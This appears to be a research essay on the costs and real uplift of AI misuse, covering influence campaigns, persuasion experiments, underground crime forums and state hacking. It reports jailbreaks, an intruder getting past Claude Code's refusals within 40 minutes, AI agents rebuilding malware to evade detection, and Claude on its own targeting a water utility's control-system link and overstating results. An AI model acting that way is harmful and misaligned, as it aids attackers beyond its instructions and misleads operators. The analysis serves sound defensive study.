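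If a language model drafts the posts, a person still has to check them. Let α be how many times faster checking is than writing, p the share of drafts that are usable, and IC the cost of running the model for one draft. Then

cost per usable post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p

Musser took α to be between 2 and 10, based on studies of programmers who use AI. On average, the model starts to save money once a quarter of its drafts are usable. If three-quarters are usable, a campaign of 10 million posts saves about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

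The AI prices in this calculation are out of date. In 2023, GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens written, but by late 2025 DeepSeek was charging $0.28 per million tokens read and $0.42 per million written. The table repeats the calculation with DeepSeek's prices and Musser's wage figures, assuming that the model reads 500 tokens and writes 40 for each post.

| Method | Cost per usable post | 10 million posts |
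|---|---|---|
| People write everything | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| 2023 model, 75% usable, people check | $0.13 | $1.3 million |
| Late-2025 prices, 75% usable, people check | $0.12 | $1.2 million |
| Late-2025 prices, all usable, people check | $0.09 | $0.9 million |
| Late-2025 prices, nobody checks | $0.00016 | $1,600 |

The cost of running the model has fallen by almost 99%, but this saves less than two cents per post as long as somebody is paid to read the drafts. Operators save much more by not paying for that review, and today's models are good enough to make this possible for most short comments. Few operators post enough to save millions. In the data that Twitter released on campaigns it removed between 2018 and 2021, only three countries' operations had posted more than 10 million tweets. A campaign of 100,000 posts would save at most $44,000.

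Musser also asked whether AI companies could cancel the saving by catching propagandists and closing their accounts. Each closure loses the operator perhaps half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. If the only alternative were writing by hand, the company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to remove the benefit of a model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time. But if the operator can switch to a downloadable model that is 90% as good, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

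A case from OpenAI's February 2026 report shows this kind of switch. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also described running Chinese open-weight models locally.

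### What accounts cost

Most platforms verify a new user by texting a code to their phone, and SIM farms will receive that code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a University of Cambridge index that tracks these fees daily in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but 26 cents with an American number, 10 cents with a British one and 8 cents with a Russian one. SIM cards cost more in Japan and Australia, and buyers there have to show identification.

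The price also depends on the platform. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* puts it at about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X with an American number. Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp tend to jump in countries about to hold national elections, which suggests that influence operations are among the buyers.

Suppose each fake account posts 20 times a day, a quota that OpenAI found in one operation's instructions, and lasts ten days before the platform removes it. Ten million posts then require 50,000 accounts, which cost $13,000 to verify with American phone numbers or about $247,000 with Japanese ones. If the platform removes every account after one day, these costs rise to $130,000 and almost $2.5 million. So accounts can cost far more than AI-written text where phone numbers are expensive and platforms act quickly, but American accounts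 are cheap whether they last one day or ten.

Meta told the British Parliament that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems found 99.9% of them before any user complained. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users that quarter. With around two billion daily users, this is roughly 100 million accounts.

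Operators can also buy engagement. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments in 2022–23. At five euro cents each, the comments were much cheaper than the handwritten posts in Musser's analysis, and cheaper than AI drafts that a person checks. These comments were probably short and generic, but they are part of the baseline for measuring what AI adds.

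### Who saw the posts

A newly verified account has no followers, so its posts can easily go unseen however well they are written. OpenAI found a natural test of this while investigating Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but better writing seems unlikely to have closed a gap that large.

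The campaign against Takaichi had plenty of labour. The user's reports described an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, aimed at many targets. Yet none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and its tweets typically got no likes or replies. The user also reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Replacing the staff with a model would have saved their wages but wouldn't have brought in any viewers.

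OpenAI grades campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay on one platform and spread no further, to 6, for campaigns that provoke a policy response or a call for violence. A campaign reaches 4 when mainstream media pick it up. The table adds two later OpenAI reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

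| Campaign | Reported | Audience | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs | June 2026 | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Fake Russian-run think tank | August 2026 | Few views per post, but 10,000–20,000 followers on each Telegram channel | Low 3 |
| Rybar | February 2026 | 1.4 million subscribers to its main channel | High 3 |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | February 2026 | A few hundred followers per page, and articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
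| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | February 2026 | At most about 3,000 followers per page, and articles on news sites | Low 4 |

The two campaigns with the highest grades had smaller social media followings than Rybar or the think tank. They got their grades by placing articles in news outlets that already had readers.

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian and an Iranian campaign that relied on the same approach. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the campaigns received grades of 4 and 5, and that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russians set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. They also used ChatGPT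 to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. The Iranians invented seven journalists and used their names to place or republish nearly 100 articles over 15 months in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The Iranians also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

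AI was more useful for the articles than for the comments. Operators used ChatGPT to polish long pieces and write pitches to editors. Editors are more likely to accept a contributor who writes fluent English, so good writing can help an operator reach an audience when a gatekeeper controls access to it. But a few competent human writers could have produced the 100 articles. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

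Other campaigns built their own audiences. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, that spent about $21,400 on advertisements and had 184,200 followers on its Facebook pages. If the advertisements brought in all the followers, each follower cost about 12 cents. The network attracted followers with patriotic posts that avoided politics, then began to mix in political material. An Iranian network of meme accounts had about 79,400 followers on Instagram, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), and Meta judged its reach "moderate". Its operators asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate, but none agreed.

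An operator can spend what it saves on writing on advertisements to reach more people, provided that the platform runs them. Meta says it usually blocks advertisements from Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent campaign, before anyone sees them, though the scam advertisements showed that it has not always been so strict. Every network in Meta's August report used AI in some way, but Meta still found them through their behaviour and technical traces, which better text does little to hide.

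All these figures come from campaigns that were caught. An undetected campaign could have a much larger audience, and both companies have a reason to say they acted before the campaigns did much harm. Follower counts could also be too high, since operators can buy fake followers. The reports are therefore better evidence of what kind of distribution works than of how much influence such campaigns have in total.

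### Conversations that change minds

The best argument for taking AI more seriously is that a chatbot, unlike a post, can answer a person's objections. In the largest test, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations changed views 41% to 52% more than a single written message from the same model did. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

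The same month, Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on experiments conducted before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier American elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around ten points.

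Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to include the cost of getting people to talk. They first compared persuasion alone, in an experiment where about 5,200 Americans either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case for it, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and the increase had shrunk to about five points a month later. A second experiment of similar size used a newer model, real campaign advertisements and three issues, and again found no consistent advantage for the chatbot.

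Chen and colleagues then paid for Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including five cents for the model. Dividing $3.68 by a lasting effect of five percentage points gives $74 per person persuaded. Offering a $1 gift card lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting through a survey website lowered it to $48. They estimated that an ordinary video advertisement costs $100 per person persuaded.

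The comparison depends heavily on an assumption about how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life, where people often ignore advertisements. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%, and doesn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per person persuaded, as published | With 14% of the survey effect |
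|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, survey website | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The last column probably underrates the chatbot, because someone who types replies is at least paying attention. But even at its full survey effect, the chatbot costs about seven to ten times as much as an advertisement at the experts' median. It is cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their effect. A more persuasive model could change this, since doubling the lasting effect would halve the chatbot's cost per person, but a cheaper model couldn't, since it would save at most five cents per conversation.

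Payment also doesn't solve the problem of scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the gift card, only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000. The survey website has around 110,000 active American users, so recruiting there could persuade 5,500.

A covert operator could try to avoid these costs by tricking people into a conversation. In the tuition experiment, the chatbot was just as persuasive when it admitted to being an AI as when it claimed to be human, so a disguise would mainly help get people to talk. If each conversation cost only the five cents for the model and worked as well as in the survey, persuading one person would cost $1.

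Researchers at the University of Zurich came close to testing this. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, their AI accounts posed as people and posted more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum whose users invite others to change their minds. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed users' minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The users hadn't consented to the experiment, and after they protested, the researchers dropped their plans to publish. The forum's users are an unusually good audience because they ask for arguments. The Iranian comments were posted where nobody had asked for them, and most got no reply.

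### Writing for chatbots to repeat

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots, so an operator who could influence the answers would have an audience without having to build one. A Russian network known as Pravda may be trying to do this. Its roughly 150 websites copy articles from Russian state media and Telegram channels and translate them into dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, and the company NewsGuard found that the main English-language site had only about 1,000 visitors a month.

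In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers. In a study published that August, Alyukov and colleagues found that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of 416 answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. Most of those references were in answers to narrow questions that few reliable sources had covered.

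The two results are compatible. NewsGuard asked only about stories that the network was known to promote, and worded some of its questions as a propagandist would. Together, the results suggest that seeding works best on obscure subjects, where a chatbot can find little else. That limits the audience, because few people ask about obscure subjects. Seeding could still matter in the first hours of a crisis, when many people ask about something that reliable outlets haven't yet covered.

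Pravda needs little generative AI, since it mostly copies and translates articles. Any gain would come from other people using chatbots. That still counts as uplift, because hardly anyone would encounter its articles without them.

### Were the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, more misinformation would make little difference, because there is already plenty and most of it reaches a small group who look for it. Better quality would add little, since propagandists could already make convincing fakes when they wanted to. Personalised messages would also have little effect, because tailoring makes only a small difference and the operator still has to deliver the messages.

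The evidence since then strongly supports their point about quantity. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024, and many of the campaigns that Meta and OpenAI have exposed since then produced large amounts of material that reached almost nobody. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual made them less than one percentage point more persuasive on average.

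The claim about quality has held up less well. The planted Iranian articles show that fluent writing can get an unknown author published, and the large experiments show that a model can persuade through conversation in a way that earlier fakes couldn't. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked news site that began using a language model in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But the participants were given the articles to read, so the survey doesn't establish whether the site gained real readers.

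Schroeder and colleagues (2026) think the main danger is "swarms" of AI agents, which judging single posts would miss. These agents keep up consistent identities, join online communities and adapt to what works, until a fringe view looks like common opinion. They could slowly earn the followers that new accounts lack, and each would need very little human labour. No public takedown report through October 2026 describes a swarm that has managed this. Meta has found some of these methods in use, including AI-automated comments from an Israeli firm and Russian personas with matching AI-generated photographs, videos and research articles. It caught those networks through signs of coordination, which would be harder to find if each agent behaved like a separate person.

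## Underground forums: what criminals have done with AI since 2022

Takedown reports describe only the operations that somebody caught. Researchers can also learn how criminals use AI by reading what they write to one another on underground forums, many of which anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues did the first large study of what forum users have done with AI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found enormous interest but modest results. AI had spread through some low-profit schemes, but it hadn't made becoming a hacker much easier for beginners.

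### How the researchers chose what to read

The study draws on CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025, an average of about 2,600 a month. Some of these have little to do with AI, since "model" also matches threads about phones or photographic models. Software that grouped the threads by subject found 11 AI topics, none of which ever had more than 100 new threads in a month. However, even on boards known to be about AI, the software failed to assign 44% of threads to any topic.

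Nobody could read all of this closely, so the researchers took three samples.

| Sample | Threads | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | Spread across dates and forums |
| By topic | 300 | Spread across the subjects the software had found |
| By AI classifier | 2,603 | Threads that a language model labelled as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking |

Two people analysed these 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

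The classifier, a small model run on the researchers' own computers, labelled 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier and 244 as cases where AI had changed how someone worked. Almost all of these labels were wrong, so the researchers didn't use them. About 80% of the threads the classifier picked did concern AI and coding, but Hughes and colleagues warn that this sample alone would have given a misleading picture, because the classifier found what they had set it to look for. The other two samples included more common uses of AI that it had missed.

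### Crime as a start-up

The researchers interpreted the threads using a framework from *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021), which treats a new kind of cybercrime as a start-up company. The table applies the framework's six parts to pharmacy spam.

| Part | Question | Pharmacy spam |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What has to exist first? | Email and online card payments |
| Barriers to entry | What does a newcomer need? | A botnet, or the money to rent one |
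| Paths to scale | How can the business grow? | Affiliate programmes that supply the shop and the pills |
| Bottlenecks | What holds growth back? | The few banks willing to take the payments |
| Defenders | Who is trying to stop it, and how well? | Spam filters, blacklists and card companies |
| Saturation | What eventually ends growth? | Too many spammers selling to the same customers |

Unlike many start-ups, criminals have no investors. A post by the framework's creators on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, compares a criminal gang to a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang has to pay for experiments out of its profits, which gives it a reason to stay with methods that already work.

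If AI writes code for criminals, it mainly lowers the barriers to entry. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill was already a small barrier, because most criminals use tools made by someone else. They think administration, customer management and cashing out hold back more criminal businesses.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

From early 2023, sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, of which WormGPT was the best known. These chatbots got a lot of attention from the press and security companies, but on the forums people mostly asked for free access or speculated about how the tools might change hacking. Those who had tried them often complained that the code didn't work unless an expert corrected it. The researchers found no significant evidence that a beginner had learned to hack from one of these products or used one to build a working tool.

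In 2024, people claiming to have developed one of the products complained on a forum that the press had exaggerated it. They wrote that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results from GPT-J, the free model it ran on. Many of the competing products probably added just as little to existing models. An earlier study that Hughes and colleagues cite found that 212 criminal AI services relied on only eight underlying ones.

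Forum discussion of these products has declined since early 2024, but people still sell them. Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon sees a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Underhill (2026, *DIG AI*) describes an uncensored chatbot that appeared there in 2025. The growing number of products shows that sellers expect to find buyers, as WormGPT's sellers did.

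*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, provides some evidence about the quality of AI-generated malicious code. Xanthorox AI sells such code for as little as $300, but code from tools like it often contains serious errors. Two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, share the same encryption flaws, which came from templates that WormGPT generated. Such flaws can cost a gang money because they may let victims recover their files without paying.

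### Who gets help with code

Ordinary chatbots were more useful, mostly to people who could already program. These users broke a job into small, generic pieces and knew enough to notice mistakes. One spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Like most of the success stories, this had nothing to do with crime; people were usually describing their day jobs or hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software flaw or significantly improve malware.

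Beginners did better with ready-made scripts than with AI-written code, which they couldn't repair when it failed. Sellers often give away scripts that have become less effective but still mostly work. The uplift for beginners was therefore small, even though AI could write far more code than they could. The British ransomware seller in Anthropic's threat report seems to be an exception, because the seller apparently couldn't have written the important parts without Claude.

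Beginners also come to the forums for company. Hughes and colleagues found that new users wanted to learn from other people and belong to a group, and that many users resented members who posted chatbot answers. Even a chatbot that explains hacking well therefore replaces only part of what a beginner gets from a forum.

### Where AI caught on, and what it earned

The most practical discussion was about schemes that make a tiny amount of money many times over. Search-engine spammers publish large numbers of web pages, push them up Google's rankings and collect the advertising revenue. They used language models to write text for the pages. Other users generated e-books, or ran social media bots whose posts varied enough to look human. Many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and most still required hours of copying, pasting and editing.

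Romance fraudsters used AI to write messages, clone voices and get fake profiles through identity checks. One forum user, who sold sexual content under a false identity, described answering customers in a cloned voice and using live deepfake video only for the few who insisted on a call. Fully automated chat worked less well. In 2025, a forum user warned that a complicated question was enough to expose the bot.

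Many people who had adopted AI complained that they were earning less. From 2024, search-engine spammers blamed Google's AI summaries, which give readers an answer without sending them to a website. Many responded by publishing even more pages.

An invented example shows why they might do this. Suppose each spammer has 1,000 pages, and each page earns $1 a month. AI lets every spammer publish 5,000 pages, but the extra competition and Google's summaries reduce earnings to 15 cents a page. Each spammer now makes $750 a month instead of $1,000. Anyone who gave up AI would go back to 1,000 pages and make $150, so they all keep using it. Widespread adoption is therefore poor evidence that AI has made criminals richer.

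Romance fraudsters had similar complaints. They thought some potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead, and that others had grown suspicious of anything that looked automated. Agencies that manage performers on the subscription site OnlyFans were competing for the same men. Some forum users recommended advertising a real woman and charging more for her time.

These complaints come from small operators, and the researchers couldn't check anyone's income. Professional scammers seem to have done much better over the same period, judging by Chainalysis's estimates for cryptocurrency scams.

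Spammers have also begun trying to get chatbots to recommend their websites. They may be good at this, because they already run many accounts on Reddit, which some chatbots use as a source. One user claimed to control more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used on a niche subject, but hadn't gained any visitors from it yet.

### Guardrails as a running cost

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch what gets through. A method of getting around these guardrails is called a jailbreak. Forum users found jailbreaks fairly easily at first. After late 2024, they complained that working ones were hard to find and usually failed within a week, sometimes within days. Some switched to open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working, but they found these models slower and much less capable.

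Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails discourage large-scale misuse even when people can bypass them, because the repeated effort makes crime more expensive. Whether this holds depends on how the cost changes with use. Suppose a jailbreak takes five hours to find, at $20 an hour, and works for five days, which comes to $20 a day. Someone who makes ten requests a day pays $2 per request, while someone who makes 10,000 pays a fifth of a cent, so the cost falls mainly on small users.

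Large operations have more to lose from interruptions. An automated business stops whenever its jailbreak fails, and a reseller can't promise customers reliable access. Heavy use also gives the AI company more chances to notice and close the account. The argument that guardrails prevent crime from scaling is therefore strongest where companies catch heavy users quickly.

Prices on the forums might help measure the effect. In 2023, one seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of a real woman, or $75 for 90 of them. The researchers suggest tracking such prices over time, since customers have little reason to pay for something an ordinary chatbot will do for free. In early 2026, X's chatbot, Grok, was producing sexualised images of real people for ordinary users, who no longer needed a specialist seller.

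Guardrails do little to stop requests that look innocent, such as translating a message or fixing a website. They may also barely slow down a skilled intruder. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which Claude Code at first refused to help, but within 40 minutes the intruder had got around the refusal and begun a live attack. At the American wage of $34.55 an hour from the phishing studies, that delay cost about $23.

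### The first half of 2026

The researchers later extended the study by seven months, to 10 July 2026. This added 77,395 threads to the 97,895 from the previous three years, for a total of 175,290. Forum users were probably talking about AI more, but part of the increase may come from older threads, which enter the collection once someone adds a post with a matching word.

From January, forum users adopted Claude in large numbers for ordinary programming, such as the software and websites behind an illegal business. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a project with AI but couldn't make any money from it. If a shortage of programming had been what held them back, finishing the software should have brought in some income.

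AI also reduced what programmers on the forums could charge, and many reported getting less freelance work. Some fraudsters were taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Sophos found similar fears on underground forums. Hughes and colleagues think AI's largest effect on crime may come through the job market, if programmers who lose legitimate work turn to fraud. That harm wouldn't strictly count as uplift, because the attackers would be new.

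Discussion of phone farms and residential proxies also grew noticeably. A phone farm is a set of real phones that one person controls, so each fake account seems to have its own device. A residential proxy sends internet traffic through somebody's home connection so that it looks like an ordinary household's. Europol reports that criminals can rent these connections or hijack them through insecure home devices.

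The researchers think AI contributed substantially to the interest in phone farms. This makes sense, since a bot operator can generate posts for 1,000 accounts in minutes but still needs enough phones and home IP addresses to stop the platform from linking the accounts.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years. The researchers read 575 threads closely, but 548 of them came from the AI classifier, which selected for AI-assisted coding, so the sample can't show how common such coding was compared with other activities. But a separate count of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, which supports the finding that many users had adopted it.

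### What the forums miss

As on Dread, people with a method that works have good reason to keep quiet about it, and many users are leaving the open forums. Europol reports that people from forums such as BreachForums and XSS have moved to smaller, invitation-only groups. *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream* (Sandle, 2026) describes a shift towards Telegram.

Hughes and colleagues accept this limitation, but argue that if AI were transforming crime elsewhere, people would also be selling tools and guides for it on the open forums. Romance-baiting is a counterexample. The compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied used ChatGPT every day, and scammers buy AI tools from vendors on Telegram, yet there was little sign of this market on the forums. Finding little on the forums is therefore weak evidence about professional fraud, though the study is still good evidence about the beginners and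 small operators who post there.

Less discussion on the forums can mean that a technique failed or that it worked. The researchers took declining interest in criminal chatbots as a sign of disappointment, and a similar decline in threads about automated articles as a sign of success, because users had worked out what to do and no longer needed to ask. Their close reading supports both interpretations, but thread counts alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

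### Why other sources report faster change

Security companies and police often describe a much more dramatic change. They see different criminals, and each source has gaps of its own.

| Source | Sees best | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open forums | Beginners and small operators | Private groups and methods that people keep secret |
| Security companies | Attacks on their customers | Whether AI made an attack more successful |
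| Police | Reported crimes and seized computers | Unreported crimes and very recent changes |
| AI companies | Requests to their own models | Use of other companies' models or private ones |
| Victims' complaints | Money lost | Whether the criminal used AI |

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. That may largely reflect more groups trying AI. If nine groups had used it in 2024 and 17 in 2025, and each group had attacked at the same constant rate, the figure would have risen 89% with no increase in total attacks. CSIS notes that most of the attacks relied on existing methods. It cites CrowdStrike's view that moderately resourced groups stand to gain the most, because they know enough to check what AI produces but lack the staff of the best groups. This fits the forum finding that AI helps people who already have some skill.

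CSIS also cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones. Microsoft's figure may come from Heiding and colleagues' experiment with volunteers, which found the same ratio. If so, it does not measure how well real criminals' emails work.

Counts of online chatter vary even more. Gibson (2026), in *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream*, reports that the security company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits, whereas Sundriyal and colleagues found about 1,100 mentions of AI in eight years of posts on Dread. Flashpoint presumably covers far more places, and its total may include advertisements that sellers post repeatedly. Many mentions of AI aren't about crime. Cyber Daily reports that most of the mentions CrowdStrike found on hacking forums were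 about outages, new versions and model performance.

Security companies sell protection, which gives them a reason to emphasise new threats. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that almost every cybercrime gets reported as sophisticated, however ordinary, and blame the incentives of those reporting it. The sceptics aren't fully independent of one another either, since Collier co-wrote that paper, the forum study and the six-part framework.

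Europol is a useful source because it has no product to sell and police can read private messages on computers they seize. It says AI lowers the barriers to entering crime, which seems to contradict the forum study, but the two may be describing different barriers. A fraudster who writes poor German can now write it well with AI, while a beginner who wants to build malware still gets stuck. Europol doesn't say how many people have entered crime because of AI, so its claim is hard to test.

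American victims filed more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million, according to FBI figures that Sundriyal and colleagues cite. That is about $40,000 per complaint. But victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, and some would have lost the same amount to a criminal who didn't use it.

In a University of Edinburgh statement in May 2026, Collier advised industry "don't panic yet". He saw a more immediate danger in companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. Models have improved since then. In November, Mousicos (2026), in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*, reported on a study that found criminals using AI agents to carry out attack campaigns autonomously. Other recent reporting is closer to the forum study's findings. Sandle (2026), in *AI-as-a-service*,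 wrote in late October that criminals were mostly sharing tools, prompts and access in order to expand existing kinds of fraud.

The finding that beginners can't make AI-written code work is the most likely to go out of date, because better models make fewer mistakes and can fix more of them without help. The forum users who finished their software and still earned nothing have a different problem, because a better model would also help everyone else trying to sell the same thing.

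## Attackers who do not need a profit

The main objection to judging attacks by their costs and returns is that some attackers, such as spies and terrorists, aren't trying to make money. They may persist where a forum user whose finished software earned nothing would probably give up. A government that wants to read a minister's email doesn't care whether anyone would buy it, and the lack of profit won't deter someone who wants to poison a city's water.

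Attackers who do not need a profit can keep operating at a loss, but they still have limits. An intelligence agency has a fixed budget and few skilled people, and the hours they spend on one target aren't available for another. A terrorist may get only one attempt, and failure can lead to arrest. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi didn't need to earn anything and had hundreds of staff, yet it failed to attract an audience.

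For an attacker with a budget instead of a profit target, the profit equation reduces to

successes = (B / c) × p

where B is the budget in hours or money, c is what each attempt uses up, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI can lower c or raise p. It can also give a small chance of success to people who previously had none, which adds new attackers.

### Espionage with a smaller staff

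In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including looking for weaknesses, writing exploits, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

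Suppose an agency has 20,000 staff hours a year and each target takes 200 hours, so it can attack 100 targets. If AI does 80% to 90% of the work, each target takes 20 to 40 hours and the agency can attack 500 to 1,000. A ransomware gang would gain much less from the same saving, because it is limited by the number of victims who will pay rather than by staff hours.

The real gain is probably smaller. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. If checking takes another 20 hours per target, the agency can attack only 333 to 500. It also needs people to read what it steals, and it may run out of targets worth attacking.

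Anthropic based the 80% to 90% figure on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, so it also doesn't measure time saved. Software that carries out several operations a second will account for most of the activity in almost any intrusion, and hackers were already using automated scanners before they had language models.

Some security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont said the attackers hadn't invented anything new, which fits Anthropic's finding that they relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, for other defenders to check.

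Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does include such traces for several later cases. The table compares three of those cases with the 2025 campaign.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group (2025) | About 30 | A handful of intrusions |
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 | Took email from at least eight organisations |
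| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Got into at least two companies and took citizens' records from a government agency |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 | Got into at least 14 |

The Russian-speaking group automated the work of evading detection, which used to slow its attacks. When a security product recognised its malware, AI agents changed and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it. Spies used to lose time and effort whenever defenders learned to recognise a tool, and this automation prevents much of that loss.

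None of these cases has a baseline showing what the attackers could have done without AI. Anthropic links the Russian-speaking group to Midnight Blizzard, which got into nine American federal agencies in 2020 without a chatbot, so taking email from eight organisations isn't obviously an improvement. The activist's campaign is better evidence of uplift, since attacking 42 organisations would normally take a team. The campaign ran on stolen access to AI services, so the activist didn't pay for the computing.

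Anthropic's cases make it hard to argue that only governments can attack dozens of organisations at once. But they don't justify its conclusion that intent, more than sophistication, now separates state attackers from everyone else. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and it sees only what people do with Claude. It also found that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious intrusions.

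### The water utility

Sabotage usually takes more specialised knowledge than stealing email. Someone who wants to disrupt a water supply has to get from the utility's office computers to the separate systems that run its equipment, and then know what to do there.

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, as part of the same campaign in which an intruder needed 40 minutes to get around Claude's refusals. The main account of the utility case is *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly attack scripts that AI had written. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems and apparently hadn't set out to attack one.

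While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial side and identified it as an important target, though no one had asked it to look for one. It then tried to guess the password automatically. None of the guesses worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems.

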